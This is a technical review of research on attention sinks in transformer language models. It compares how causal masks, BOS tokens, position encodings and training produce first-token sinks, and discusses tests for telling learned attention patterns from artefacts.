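Gu and colleagues tested how the mask affects attention sinks by training small language models from scratch on 5 billion tokens each. Each model had about 60 million parameters, not counting word vectors. With an ordinary causal mask, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token.

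With a prefix mask over the first five tokens, the sink could appear on any of them, not only the first. With a sliding-window mask, it stayed on the first token of the whole text. Once that token fell outside the window, the earliest token inside it usually did not become the sink. In models with small windows, no sink developed.

The prefix experiment changed the training task as well as the mask, because the model no longer had to predict the tokens in the prefix. A cleaner comparison would use the same prediction task with both masks.

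A causal mask is not enough to produce a sink. In the standard training run, the mask was present from the start, but sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. They also did not appear when the model had too little training data. The mask alone does not determine the sink's location either. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved mainly to the second token, although the causal mask was unchanged.

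In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why masks favour early tokens. They track how much each original token contributes to a later token's vector across attention layers. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it takes in no information from other tokens. Every other token gives the first token some weight in each layer, because softmax never produces an exact zero for a permitted key. The first token's share of each later token's vector therefore approaches 100% with depth.

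In a four-token text where all heads have equal scores, the first token's share of the last token's vector is as follows:

| Attention layers | Causal mask | Bidirectional mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 72% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues prove that a sliding-window mask has the same limit but may approach it more slowly. With a prefix mask, the contributions concentrate on the prefix tokens, each of which keeps a share.

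These shares describe influence accumulated over many layers, not the weights in one attention map. In the example, every layer has the same causal map, and the last token gives 25% of its attention to the first. With a window of two tokens, the tenth token cannot attend to the first, yet the first token's influence on it still approaches 100%. The theory also applies to models with random weights, so it cannot explain why sinks develop during training.

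The calculation also leaves out residual connections, which add a token's old vector to the output of each attention layer. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) addresses this omission. If each layer in the example kept half of each token's old vector, the first token's share after ten layers would be 87% instead of 99.7%. Residual connections thus slow the process, and a real model has a limited number of layers.

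To test their theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight pairs of items and labels. They trained versions with no position encoding, with sinusoidal positions, with RoPE and with a distance penalty like ALiBi's. When the right answer was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks were more biased toward early items. RoPE and the distance penalty reduced this bias. The researchers inferred the bias from accuracy, not from attention weights.

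In another experiment, the answer was always in the first or last pair. A two-layer network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the first position but not the last. With sinusoidal positions or RoPE, it learned to favour both. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' proposal that a causal mask can replace a position encoding. But the result does not refute the earlier proof, which showed only that suitable parameters exist, and they may exist even if a small network does not learn them in training.

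Wu and colleagues also measured attention sinks directly. For each token, they counted how many of the queries that could attend to it gave it more than 0.2 of their attention weight. Their sequences had 17 tokens, so the equal-score baseline is easy to calculate.

| Mask | Baseline value for the first token |
|---|---|
| Causal | 0.24 |
| Sliding window of 5 tokens | 0.80 |
| Sliding window of 9 tokens | 0.44 |
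| Sliding window of 13 tokens | 0.31 |
| Prefix of 2 or 4 tokens | 0.24 |
| Prefix of 6 tokens | 0 |

The baseline for a small window is high because only a few queries can attend to the first token, and most of those have very few keys. In the trained networks, sinks on the first token tended to appear with larger windows. The baseline falls as the window grows, so it cannot explain this trend. It also cannot explain the sinks on a prefix of six tokens, because a head with equal scores never gives any of those tokens more than 1/6 of its attention. With the causal mask and the shorter prefixes, only the part above 0.24 is evidence of a learned sink.

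### Running a causal model without its mask

A model trained with a causal mask has never had to process information from later tokens. If an attention pattern disappears when the mask is removed, the pattern may have depended on the mask, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the model as a whole.

BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM2Vec* that the disruption can be severe but varies between models. They removed the causal mask from several decoders and used them to produce embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts. The table shows average scores out of 100 on 56 embedding tasks.

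| Model | Causal mask | Mask removed, no training | Mask removed, brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 |

The causal runs used a weighted average to combine the token vectors, while the other runs used a plain average, so the mask may not account for the whole difference. Still, Llama lost 13 points and Mistral gained 4.

The brief training took 1,000 steps, or about 100 minutes on one graphics processor for models of this size. The model had to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Llama's rapid recovery suggests that the model could use later tokens but had not learned to do so.

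BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through several models with and without the causal mask and compared each token's vectors between the two runs. In Llama-2-7B and a smaller Llama model, the vectors pointed in very different directions in almost every layer. In Mistral, they stayed very similar. Other texts and other versions of Mistral gave the same result. The researchers speculated that Mistral's training had included some bidirectional attention, perhaps through a prefix mask.

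Alternatively, Mistral's heads may give later tokens little weight even when the mask permits it. Adding up the weights above the diagonal of each attention map would test this, but BehnamGhader and colleagues did not report attention weights.

Fine-tuning does not always adapt a model to an unfamiliar mask. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four decoders to produce embeddings, with and without the causal mask. Most did better with it, and Mistral-7B was again the exception. But BehnamGhader and colleagues found that all four of their models did better without the causal mask after the same general kind of training, with Llama-2-7B rising from 62.96 to 64.14. Their models had first gone through the word-prediction stage, which may have let them adapt to the new mask.

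In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), a model that first learned to compress text under a causal mask produced better embeddings when it kept that mask. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two stages of training.

*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder, 2025) confirms that decoders fine-tuned without the mask label individual words well. The paper's own method kept the mask and did considerably better, but it also had the model write out its answers and gave it worked examples, so the result does not show which mask is better.

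All these studies measured task performance or internal vectors, so they do not show which attention patterns survive a change of mask. They show, however, that the same change can be mild in one model and disruptive in another. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping each model's original mask when measuring what the model learned in pretraining.

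This matters for Ruscio and colleagues' experiment, which removed the mask from Llama and Mistral models without retraining them. Their Llama model was a smaller relative of the one that lost 13 points, so its vectors may have changed a great deal. Mistral should have been the cleaner case, but its layer-by-layer and overall results disagree the most.

A tester can limit the disruption by changing the mask in one layer at a time and feeding that layer the vectors from the normal causal run. Scores for token pairs the causal mask already allowed then stay the same, and the only new quantity is the weight on later tokens. Brief retraining would adapt the whole model to the new mask, but it would also change the parameters that produced the original pattern.

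## Attention to the first token under all the tests

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. This attention sink is hard to explain because the first token is unusual in three ways at once: it has the lowest position index, is often the BOS token, and can attend only to itself under a causal mask.

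### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Three features of the first token could explain why heads attend to it. The index hypothesis is that heads attend to whichever token has index 0. The BOS hypothesis is that they attend to the BOS token, wherever it is. The mask hypothesis is that they attend to the first visible token, which the mask leaves with no earlier token to attend to.

A position shift leaves no token with index 0, so the index hypothesis predicts that the sink disappears. The other two hypotheses predict no change, because the BOS token still comes first in the text and still attends only to itself.

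Moving BOS later in the sequence puts an ordinary token at index 0 and makes it the first visible token. The sink should move with BOS if it depends on the BOS token itself, but stay at index 0 if it depends on the index or on being the first visible token. Replacing BOS with an ordinary word should remove the sink only under the BOS hypothesis.

Left padding with a correct mask and order positions changes none of the three features. With column positions, index 0 belongs to a padding token that no real token can attend to, so the index hypothesis predicts that the sink disappears. If the program also fails to mask the padding, real tokens can attend to the first padding token.

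A tester can also separate the mask hypothesis from the other two by barring a later token from attending to anything before it, so that, like the first token, it can attend only to itself.

| Change | Index hypothesis | BOS hypothesis | Mask hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shift | Sink disappears | Sink stays | Sink stays |
| BOS moved to a later place | Stays on the opening token | Moves with BOS | Stays on the opening token |
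| BOS replaced by an ordinary word | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| Left padding, masked, order positions | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Left padding, masked, column positions | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Left padding, unmasked, column positions | Moves to the first padding token | Stays on BOS | Moves to the first padding token |
| Later token barred from attending to earlier ones | Stays | Stays | Second sink on that token |

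The table assumes a single cause. A model with two causes can have two sinks after BOS moves.

### The position index in RoPE models

*What are you sinking?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, attributes the sink to RoPE. The rotation for the first token is the identity, which leaves the token's query and key unchanged, and the paper argues that this gives the token an advantage. But a position shift gives the first token a non-identity rotation without changing any score, so the missing rotation cannot be the cause.

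Distance might still matter, because the first token is the farthest key from every query. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by giving only the first key a random new position index. They used texts of 64 tokens without BOS and measured the sink rate, the share of heads in which a token receives an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen2 7B, Pythia 1B and two Llama models, the sink rate of the first token changed by less than 3 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, which had almost no sink without BOS, it rose from 3% to 15%. The experiment did not change the queries' indices, so it does not rule out every effect of RoPE.

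Attention sinks also form without any position encoding. Gu and colleagues trained small models with different position encoding schemes and found a sink rate of 20% with no position encoding, 18% with RoPE, 21% with ALiBi and 33% with learned absolute positions.

### Moving and replacing the BOS token

Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8, counting from zero, and in a separate test replaced it with a random uncommon word. They scored each position by the average attention weight it received in the head that attended to it most.

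| Model | Input | Position measured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | BOS first | 0 | Not given |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BOS at position 8 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BOS at position 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Uncommon word first | 0 | Below 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | BOS first | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | BOS at position 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | Uncommon word first | 0 | Below 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No BOS | 0 | 1.00 |

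They conclude that the sink follows the BOS token. The scores at position 8 support this, but in Llama, position 0 still scored 0.59 when it held an ordinary token. That weight must come from a different head, because on texts of 256 tokens, a head that gives position 8 an average weight of 0.92 can give position 0 at most 0.11. Llama therefore had one sink on BOS and another at position 0.

The replacement results are weaker. For Mistral, "below 0.40" does not establish a decrease, because the score was only 0.27 with BOS. That starting value is surprisingly low, since other researchers found sinks on BOS in most of Mistral's heads. The table of scores does not list the layer, so these figures may come from one where sinks are weak.

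Kiya and colleagues exchanged BOS with the 16th token and counted heads across all layers. These are the sink rates:

| Model | First place, BOS there | First place, BOS moved | 16th place, BOS moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In Llama 2, the rates of 92% and 76% imply that at least 68% of the heads had both sinks. This result fits a combination of the BOS and mask hypotheses. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with BOS.

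Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS altogether, so that the first word opened the text.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | From the third layer on, with BOS | From the third layer on, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

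In the Llama models, BOS affected the sink rate only in the first two layers. In later layers, the first token became a sink even without BOS. This contradicts the score below 0.05 that Ruscio and colleagues found for Llama 3.2 1B. Their choice of an uncommon word probably does not explain the difference, because Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of about 90% in Llama models on texts of random tokens.

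Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, which hides the first token from later ones. But they tested version 0.3, and Mistral had dropped the window in version 0.2, so the window could explain the dependence only through its effect on earlier training. Gu and colleagues also found first-token sinks without BOS in small models trained with a window. Mistral's dependence on BOS may vary with the version or the input, since Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 75% on random tokens in a Mistral 7B whose version they don't specify.

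Like BOS, the end-of-text token has this effect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes the same kind of test with this token in two models. When inserted, it became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of evaluations of one model and in 71% to 99% of evaluations of the other, which had a trained gate on its attention. Both models also had a sink at the first position without the inserted token.

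### One architecture, trained with and without BOS

Llama and Mistral differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show why only one depends on BOS. Barbero and colleagues trained models with the same architecture, which had about 120 million parameters and used RoPE. Training programs usually join documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin in the middle of a sentence. The researchers varied whether and where BOS appeared in these pieces.

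| Training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, attention only within documents | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

(For the model trained without BOS, the end-of-text token took its place in the test.)

The model trained without BOS supports the mask hypothesis, because its sink formed on whatever token came first. The model that always had BOS in front supports the BOS hypothesis, because when BOS was removed, the first word became the first visible token but attracted almost no attention.

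The increase in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. This model had never processed a text without BOS, so its vectors may have been abnormal throughout. The missing sink could be a cause of the poor predictions or another effect of the unfamiliar input.

### Tokens that attend only to themselves

The mask hypothesis predicts that a later token will become a sink if it cannot attend to earlier ones. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in Llama 2 7B. When the researchers blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens and left the rules for all later tokens unchanged, the blocked token became a new sink.

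Kiya and colleagues did the same to the 16th token in five models, again without BOS.

| Model | Sink rate of the 16th token, normal mask | Sink rate of the 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15% |

Changing only the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the full effect, while changing three middle or late layers produced almost none of it. The early layers therefore mark the token in some way, and later heads respond to the mark.

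The mark begins with averaging. For the first token, a head's output is simply that token's own value vector, not a mixture. Peng and colleagues model each value as a part shared by all tokens plus an individual part that points in a random direction. If every value has length 1 and the shared part has squared length c, the expected squared length of the output is

c + (1 − c) Σⱼ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. With c = 0.25, the first token's output has squared length 1. A token that attends equally to four tokens gets 0.44, and one that attends equally to sixteen gets 0.30, because the individual parts largely cancel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 for the first token to 0.59 for the token at index 64.

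Peng and colleagues argue that later parts of the model detect the greater length and stability of the first token's output. Their formula suggests that the relevant feature is instead the output's difference from the average output, since averaging preserves the shared part and removes the individual one. An experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with the formula. A token became a sink when they increased the difference between its attention output and the average output, but not when they lengthened the whole vector by the same factor.

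Each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, acts next. Li and colleagues found that one of its units in Llama 2 responds strongly to the first token and writes very large numbers into a few entries of that token's vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a first-token vector about 14 times as long as those in the middle of a text. The large entries determine the vector's direction, so the first token's key points in nearly the same direction for every text. Heads can then learn queries that match this direction. Gu and colleagues found that the first key in Llama 3 8B is short but makes a small angle with most queries, which gives it a high score.

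Repeating one word throughout a text tests this account. If every token has the same value v, the weighted average is v for any set of weights:

Σⱼ aⱼv = v

When a text repeats a single token, all the tokens have identical vectors in each layer of a model with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding, so the first token has no advantage. Gu and colleagues found sink rates of 0% in Llama and Mistral models on such texts, but 62% in GPT-2 XL, where learned position vectors still distinguish the tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-2 kept its sink and that Llama 2 and BLOOM lost theirs.

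Kiya and colleagues then put a different word in the second position, so that every token except the first received a mixture. The first-token sink returned in about 80% of the heads in both Llama models and 54% in Qwen2. It returned in only 16% of Mistral's heads and in none of Pythia's, so this mechanism does not fully explain the sink in those two models.

Unmasked left padding also puts identical tokens at the start of a text. Peng and colleagues created a similar input by repeating the BOS token. With eight copies instead of one, the loss on the text rose from 3.22 to 3.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 2.44 to 2.91 in Mistral. They did not report where the attention went, but the higher loss is consistent with an attention sink spread over several tokens.

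Without a causal mask, the first token should have no such advantage. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token was the strongest sink in less than 0.1% of cases in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator whose tokens can all attend to one another. That model also differs from a language model in many other ways.

### The first position vector in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses a different mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in the version with 124 million parameters. Each GPT-2 head adds a trained vector b, called a bias, to every query. The score then has two parts (leaving out the division by √d):

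(qᵢ + b) · kⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The term b · kⱼ does not depend on the query's content, so it raises or lowers the score of token j for every query. In a row of 30 equal scores, raising one by 3.6 gives its token a weight of 0.56.

The first token gets its high score in three steps:

1. The model adds the position vector for index 0 to the token's embedding.
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns this vector into one with three very large entries.
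3. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as b.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured the average weight on the first token from queries in the second half of the text, in layers 4 to 11. If all scores were equal, this average would be 0.034.

| Change | Average weight on the first token |
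|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Processed position signals of the first two tokens exchanged | 0.035 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key-matrix columns for the three large entries set to zero | 0.367 |
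| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

The embedding result counts against the BOS hypothesis, since the sink remained when the model had no information about the first token's identity. Replacing the position vector removed the sink even though the first token still attended only to itself, which counts against the mask hypothesis. Removing the query biases left almost half of the effect, so other mechanisms in GPT-2 must also direct attention to the first token.

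A position shift should therefore remove this sink, and so should left padding with column positions. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues got better results from shifted models when they kept the first token at its usual position.

### A fixed token during pretraining

Training can also move the sink to a chosen position. Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training sequence, and the sink formed on that token instead of the first. They kept the same position scheme, so the scheme alone cannot determine where the sink forms, and neither can the mask.

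Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed token at different distances from the start. In the second position, it drew attention away from the first token. When it was at about the 16th position or later, the first token was the sink again.

A possible reason is that a causal mask hides the fixed token from every position before it. When the token is in second place, only one query can't attend to it. When it is in 16th place, 15 queries can't, and all of them could use the first token as a sink. But 15 queries are a small part of a long training sequence, so this may not be the whole explanation. Training several models with the fixed token in 16th place, each on sequences of a different length, would test this. If those 15 queries are responsible, the fixed token should receive more attention in models trained on longer sequences.

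### Different causes in different models

All these models can produce the same bright first column in an attention map, but they respond differently to the tests.

| Model | First position index | BOS token | First visible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Main cause | Not needed | Not sufficient |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Little or no effect | Creates a sink | Creates a sink |
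| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Little or no effect | Creates most of the sink | Weak effect |
| Qwen2 7B | Little or no effect | No BOS token | Creates a sink |
| Small RoPE model, BOS always first in training | Excluded by the algebra | Needed | Not sufficient |
| Small RoPE model, no BOS in training | Excluded by the algebra | Not needed | Most likely cause |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that training matters, because those models share an architecture. Models differ in how they mark the sink token, but they are more alike in what they do next. Both GPT-2 and the Llama models give that token a vector with a few very large entries and a key that matches most queries.

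We can't infer anything about GPT-2 from a sink that survives a position shift in Llama. Within Llama, removing BOS does not test whether BOS can create a sink, because the first visible token becomes the sink instead. To detect both causes, BOS itself and the first position, the tester has to keep BOS in the text, move it away from the first position, and measure attention at the first position and at BOS's new position.

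### Whether the sink is useful

Many researchers explain sinks by the rule that the weights in each row must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is convenient because its value vector is usually short and adds little to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as a gate. The sink shrinks the contribution of the other tokens, as unmasked padding does, so a weight of 0.9 on a sink with a value close to zero reduces the head's output to about a tenth of what it would be without the sink. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, which has the shortest value vector.

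Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by giving each head an extra trained key with a value of zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, with almost no change in loss. They also replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to one. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45% to 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

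A trained sink does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added one to its model, but several heads continued to use the first token. The final design does not include the trained sink.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also limit how much information mixes between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and too much makes the tokens' vectors too similar. Attention to a short value vector slows the mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the effect spread further through the other tokens if BOS was missing. They also found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token sequences and many in those trained on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on BOS rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. These trends match the argument's predictions but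 do not show that a long-context model needs a sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), by Ran-Milo, makes the stronger claim that sinks are necessary for tasks where a model must respond only to a trigger. The claim covers only softmax attention, so it does not conflict with the success of models that use another function.

Comparisons of trained models give mixed results. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and compared an ordinary Transformer with two modified versions. One added a trained gate to the attention output. The other reserved some entries of the vectors for the first token, which strengthened the sink.

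| Model | Sink rate | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 54% | 52.3 |
| With a gate | 0.5% | 54.6 |
| With entries reserved for the first token | 71% | 54.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early helps training. But the model with almost no sink did equally well, so the sink rate alone does not predict performance. Li and colleagues found that rescaling each head's output suppressed sinks and sped up training, although rescaling could help for other reasons.

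Removing the sink from a trained model could raise its loss, because the model may have learned to rely on it, but the results conflict. Without BOS, the loss of Barbero and colleagues' small model nearly tripled, while Mistral's fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, although its sink almost vanished.

Sinks on later tokens may have another function. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that such a sink marks the tokens that attend to it, so that later layers can treat them as a group. In Phi-3 Medium, compression methods that destroyed some sinks also reduced the benefit of worked examples in the prompt. Compression changes much else in a model, so this is weak evidence that the lost sinks caused the decline. A more direct test would be to block attention to one later sink in the uncompressed model and check whether the group remains distinguishable.

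## What a passed or failed test shows

The attention sink survives a position shift in Llama and should disappear under one in GPT-2, yet in both models it depends on trained parameters. A test result therefore does not translate directly into "learned" or "not learned". The step from persistence to learning needs four premises:

1. The change preserves everything that a learned pattern would use.
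2. An artefact would not survive the change.
3. The test could have detected a difference.
4. The model can handle the changed input.

An artefact here is a pattern that the mask, the position scheme, rounding or a software fault produces independently of training. Calling a surviving pattern learned assumes premises 2 and 3, while dismissing a vanished pattern as an artefact assumes premises 1 and 4, and each of these premises is false in some known case.

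### Artefacts that survive

A causal head with equal scores gives early tokens the most attention on average, although training contributed nothing to this pattern. Masked padding and a position shift don't change the pattern, because neither affects how many earlier tokens a query can attend to. Swapping tokens doesn't change it either. An ALiBi head that ignores content produces a diagonal band, which passes the same tests.

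In a RoPE model, every pattern survives a position shift in exact arithmetic, whatever its origin. Bayes' rule shows how little such a pass is worth:

odds of learning after a pass = odds before × P(pass | learned) / P(pass | artefact)

If learned patterns and artefacts both always survive the test, a pass does not change the odds that a pattern was learned. If learned patterns survive 95% of the time and artefacts always survive, a pass lowers the probability of learning from 50% to 49%. If artefacts survived only 5% of the time, a pass would raise it from 50% to 95%.

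A pass can rule out particular causes. A stripe that persists across padding lengths does not come from unmasked padding, and one that persists after a position shift does not come from attention to a fixed index. The mask and the distance terms of the position scheme remain possible causes because neither test changes them.

### Learned patterns that disappear

A position shift preserves distances but changes absolute positions, so a head that has learned to use absolute position will fail a position-shift test. The sink in GPT-2, which depends on the trained vector for index 0, is one example. A model trained on records in a fixed format might also learn to attend to index 5 because the date is always there.

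Models fine-tuned at one shift perform worse when tested at another, which Sinha and colleagues describe as a sign of overfitting to position. But overfitting is a form of learning, so a model that fails a shift test may have learned a pattern that does not generalise.

How much a failed test matters depends on the claim. Failing a shift test is strong evidence against the claim that a head attends to the previous token wherever the text begins, but it is little evidence for or against the claim that training produced the pattern.

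### Passes without evidence

Kasa and colleagues switched 15 GPT-2 classifiers to order positions at test time, without further training. Only one label in 29,463 then changed with the padding, but five of the classifiers had become stable only because they now gave every text the same label. All 15 had used more than one label before the switch.

A constant answer cannot change with the padding, so these five passes are no evidence that the fix worked. Kasa and colleagues therefore require three things of any proposed fix: the effect must disappear, the predictions must stay accurate and varied, and a deliberately vulnerable model must still show the effect, which confirms that the measurement could have detected a failure.

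The same checks apply to attention patterns. A previous-token stripe varies across queries because each query has a different target, whereas a bright first column has the same target for every query. For the vulnerable control, a tester can shift the position indices of only half the text, which disturbs RoPE and ALiBi heads too. The control should be about as subtle as the smallest effect of interest, because deleting all position information would show only that the test can detect a very large change.

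### Inputs the model cannot handle

A model has to be trained with the position rule it will use. Kasa and colleagues' classifiers lost up to 9.88 percentage points of accuracy because they were trained with column positions but used with order positions. If a tester had found a broken stripe in those classifiers' attention, the head might still have learned its pattern properly but been receiving unfamiliar vectors.

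A pattern may break because the change makes the input unfamiliar to the model. Comparing the model's prediction loss on the same texts before and after the change helps test this. If the loss stays normal, this explanation is less likely. A higher loss is ambiguous, because the head whose pattern broke may have caused it.

To separate the two, the tester can rerun the changed input while forcing the head to use its original attention weights. If the loss recovers, the change in this head caused the damage. If it does not, the main damage occurred elsewhere, and the broken stripe may be a result of it. Retraining with the new setting would also make the input familiar, but it would produce a different model, in which the head might no longer exist.

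### Networks with random weights

Padding and position tests cannot show that a pattern depends on training, because they don't change the trained parameters. A more direct test is to replace those parameters with random numbers and check whether the pattern still appears.

This test became well known through saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained image classifiers with maps from the same architectures after replacing the weights, either in one layer at a time or in every layer from the top down. A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised them with over 95% accuracy. In both tests, a method that explains what a network has learned should produce maps that differ from those of the normally trained network.

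Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel affects the output, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, a program with no training. Some other methods gave maps that still looked right, although the signs of their values no longer matched those in the original maps. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it reflects the model.

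The same reasoning applies to attention maps. If a stripe remains in a network with random weights, it can appear without training. The counterpart to shuffling labels is training a language model on texts with shuffled words, though this requires a full training run.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later pointed out, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the test's result depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, trained and random networks may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Simple gradients also passed, so the revised test gave no reason to prefer either method. Attention has the same problem on very short texts, where even an untrained causal head gives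 the first token about half its attention. The texts should be long enough that trained and untrained heads can be expected to differ.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems with the randomisation test. First, noisy maps score well, because two maps of random noise never resemble each other. Guided backpropagation scored poorly on the test but did better than simple gradients at finding regions that changed the prediction when blurred. An invariance test has the opposite bias, because maps that never change score well. Second, randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, so features that those layers ignore remain irrelevant, and a faithful map should stay partly the same.

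For attention, this second problem is extreme. The weights of a head in layer 4 depend only on the embeddings, the earlier layers and the head's own query and key matrices. Randomising every later layer leaves its map exactly as it was. What a surviving stripe shows therefore depends on which parameters are random:

| Parameters made random | What a surviving stripe shows |
|---|---|
| All of them | The stripe needs no training |
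| The head's query and key matrices | The stripe does not depend on how this head compares tokens |
| All layers before the head | The stripe does not depend on what those layers learned |
| All layers after the head | Nothing |

Another useful comparison is with a partly trained copy of the model, which shows when the stripe appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing among such alternatives based on the question. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard software found responses to photographs in a dead salmon because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number.

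The same error is easy to make with attention heads. Suppose a random head has a 1% chance of showing a stripe above some threshold. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one of GPT-2's 144 heads shows such a stripe is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76%. For the 384 heads of Pythia 410M, it is 98%. A tester who picks the strongest stripe in the trained model should therefore compare it with the strongest stripe in each random network. If the trained model were no different from 19 random networks, its strongest stripe would exceed all of theirs with probability 1 in 20.

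### Patterns before training

Randomly initialized networks already have structure. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 random sequences to an untrained GPT-2-style model, and the next token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as expected from random sampling. With a different random initialization, the most common token was different. They also found that untrained attention treats positions differently, and describe the attention sink as a by-product of this difference rather than a learned strategy.

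That claim goes further than the evidence, because attention sinks appeared in Gu and colleagues' models only after some training. The architecture may make the first token differ from the others initially, and training may then turn that difference into a sink.

Causal attention also tends to give neighbouring tokens similar vectors before any training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports a score for how reliably this happens, which was 0.39 in the embeddings of an untrained model and at least 0.84 after one layer of causal attention. When attention weights are nearly equal, token 50 averages 50 value vectors and token 51 averages the same 50 and one more, so their outputs are almost the same. Similar vectors don't imply a diagonal stripe in an untrained model's attention weights, because a random head has no built-in preference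 for similar vectors.

Summary scores can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many features, and scored how well automatically generated descriptions matched those features. Trained and randomised models had similar scores. A trained model that received random vectors in place of its token embeddings scored near chance, so much of the score probably reflected structure in the input.

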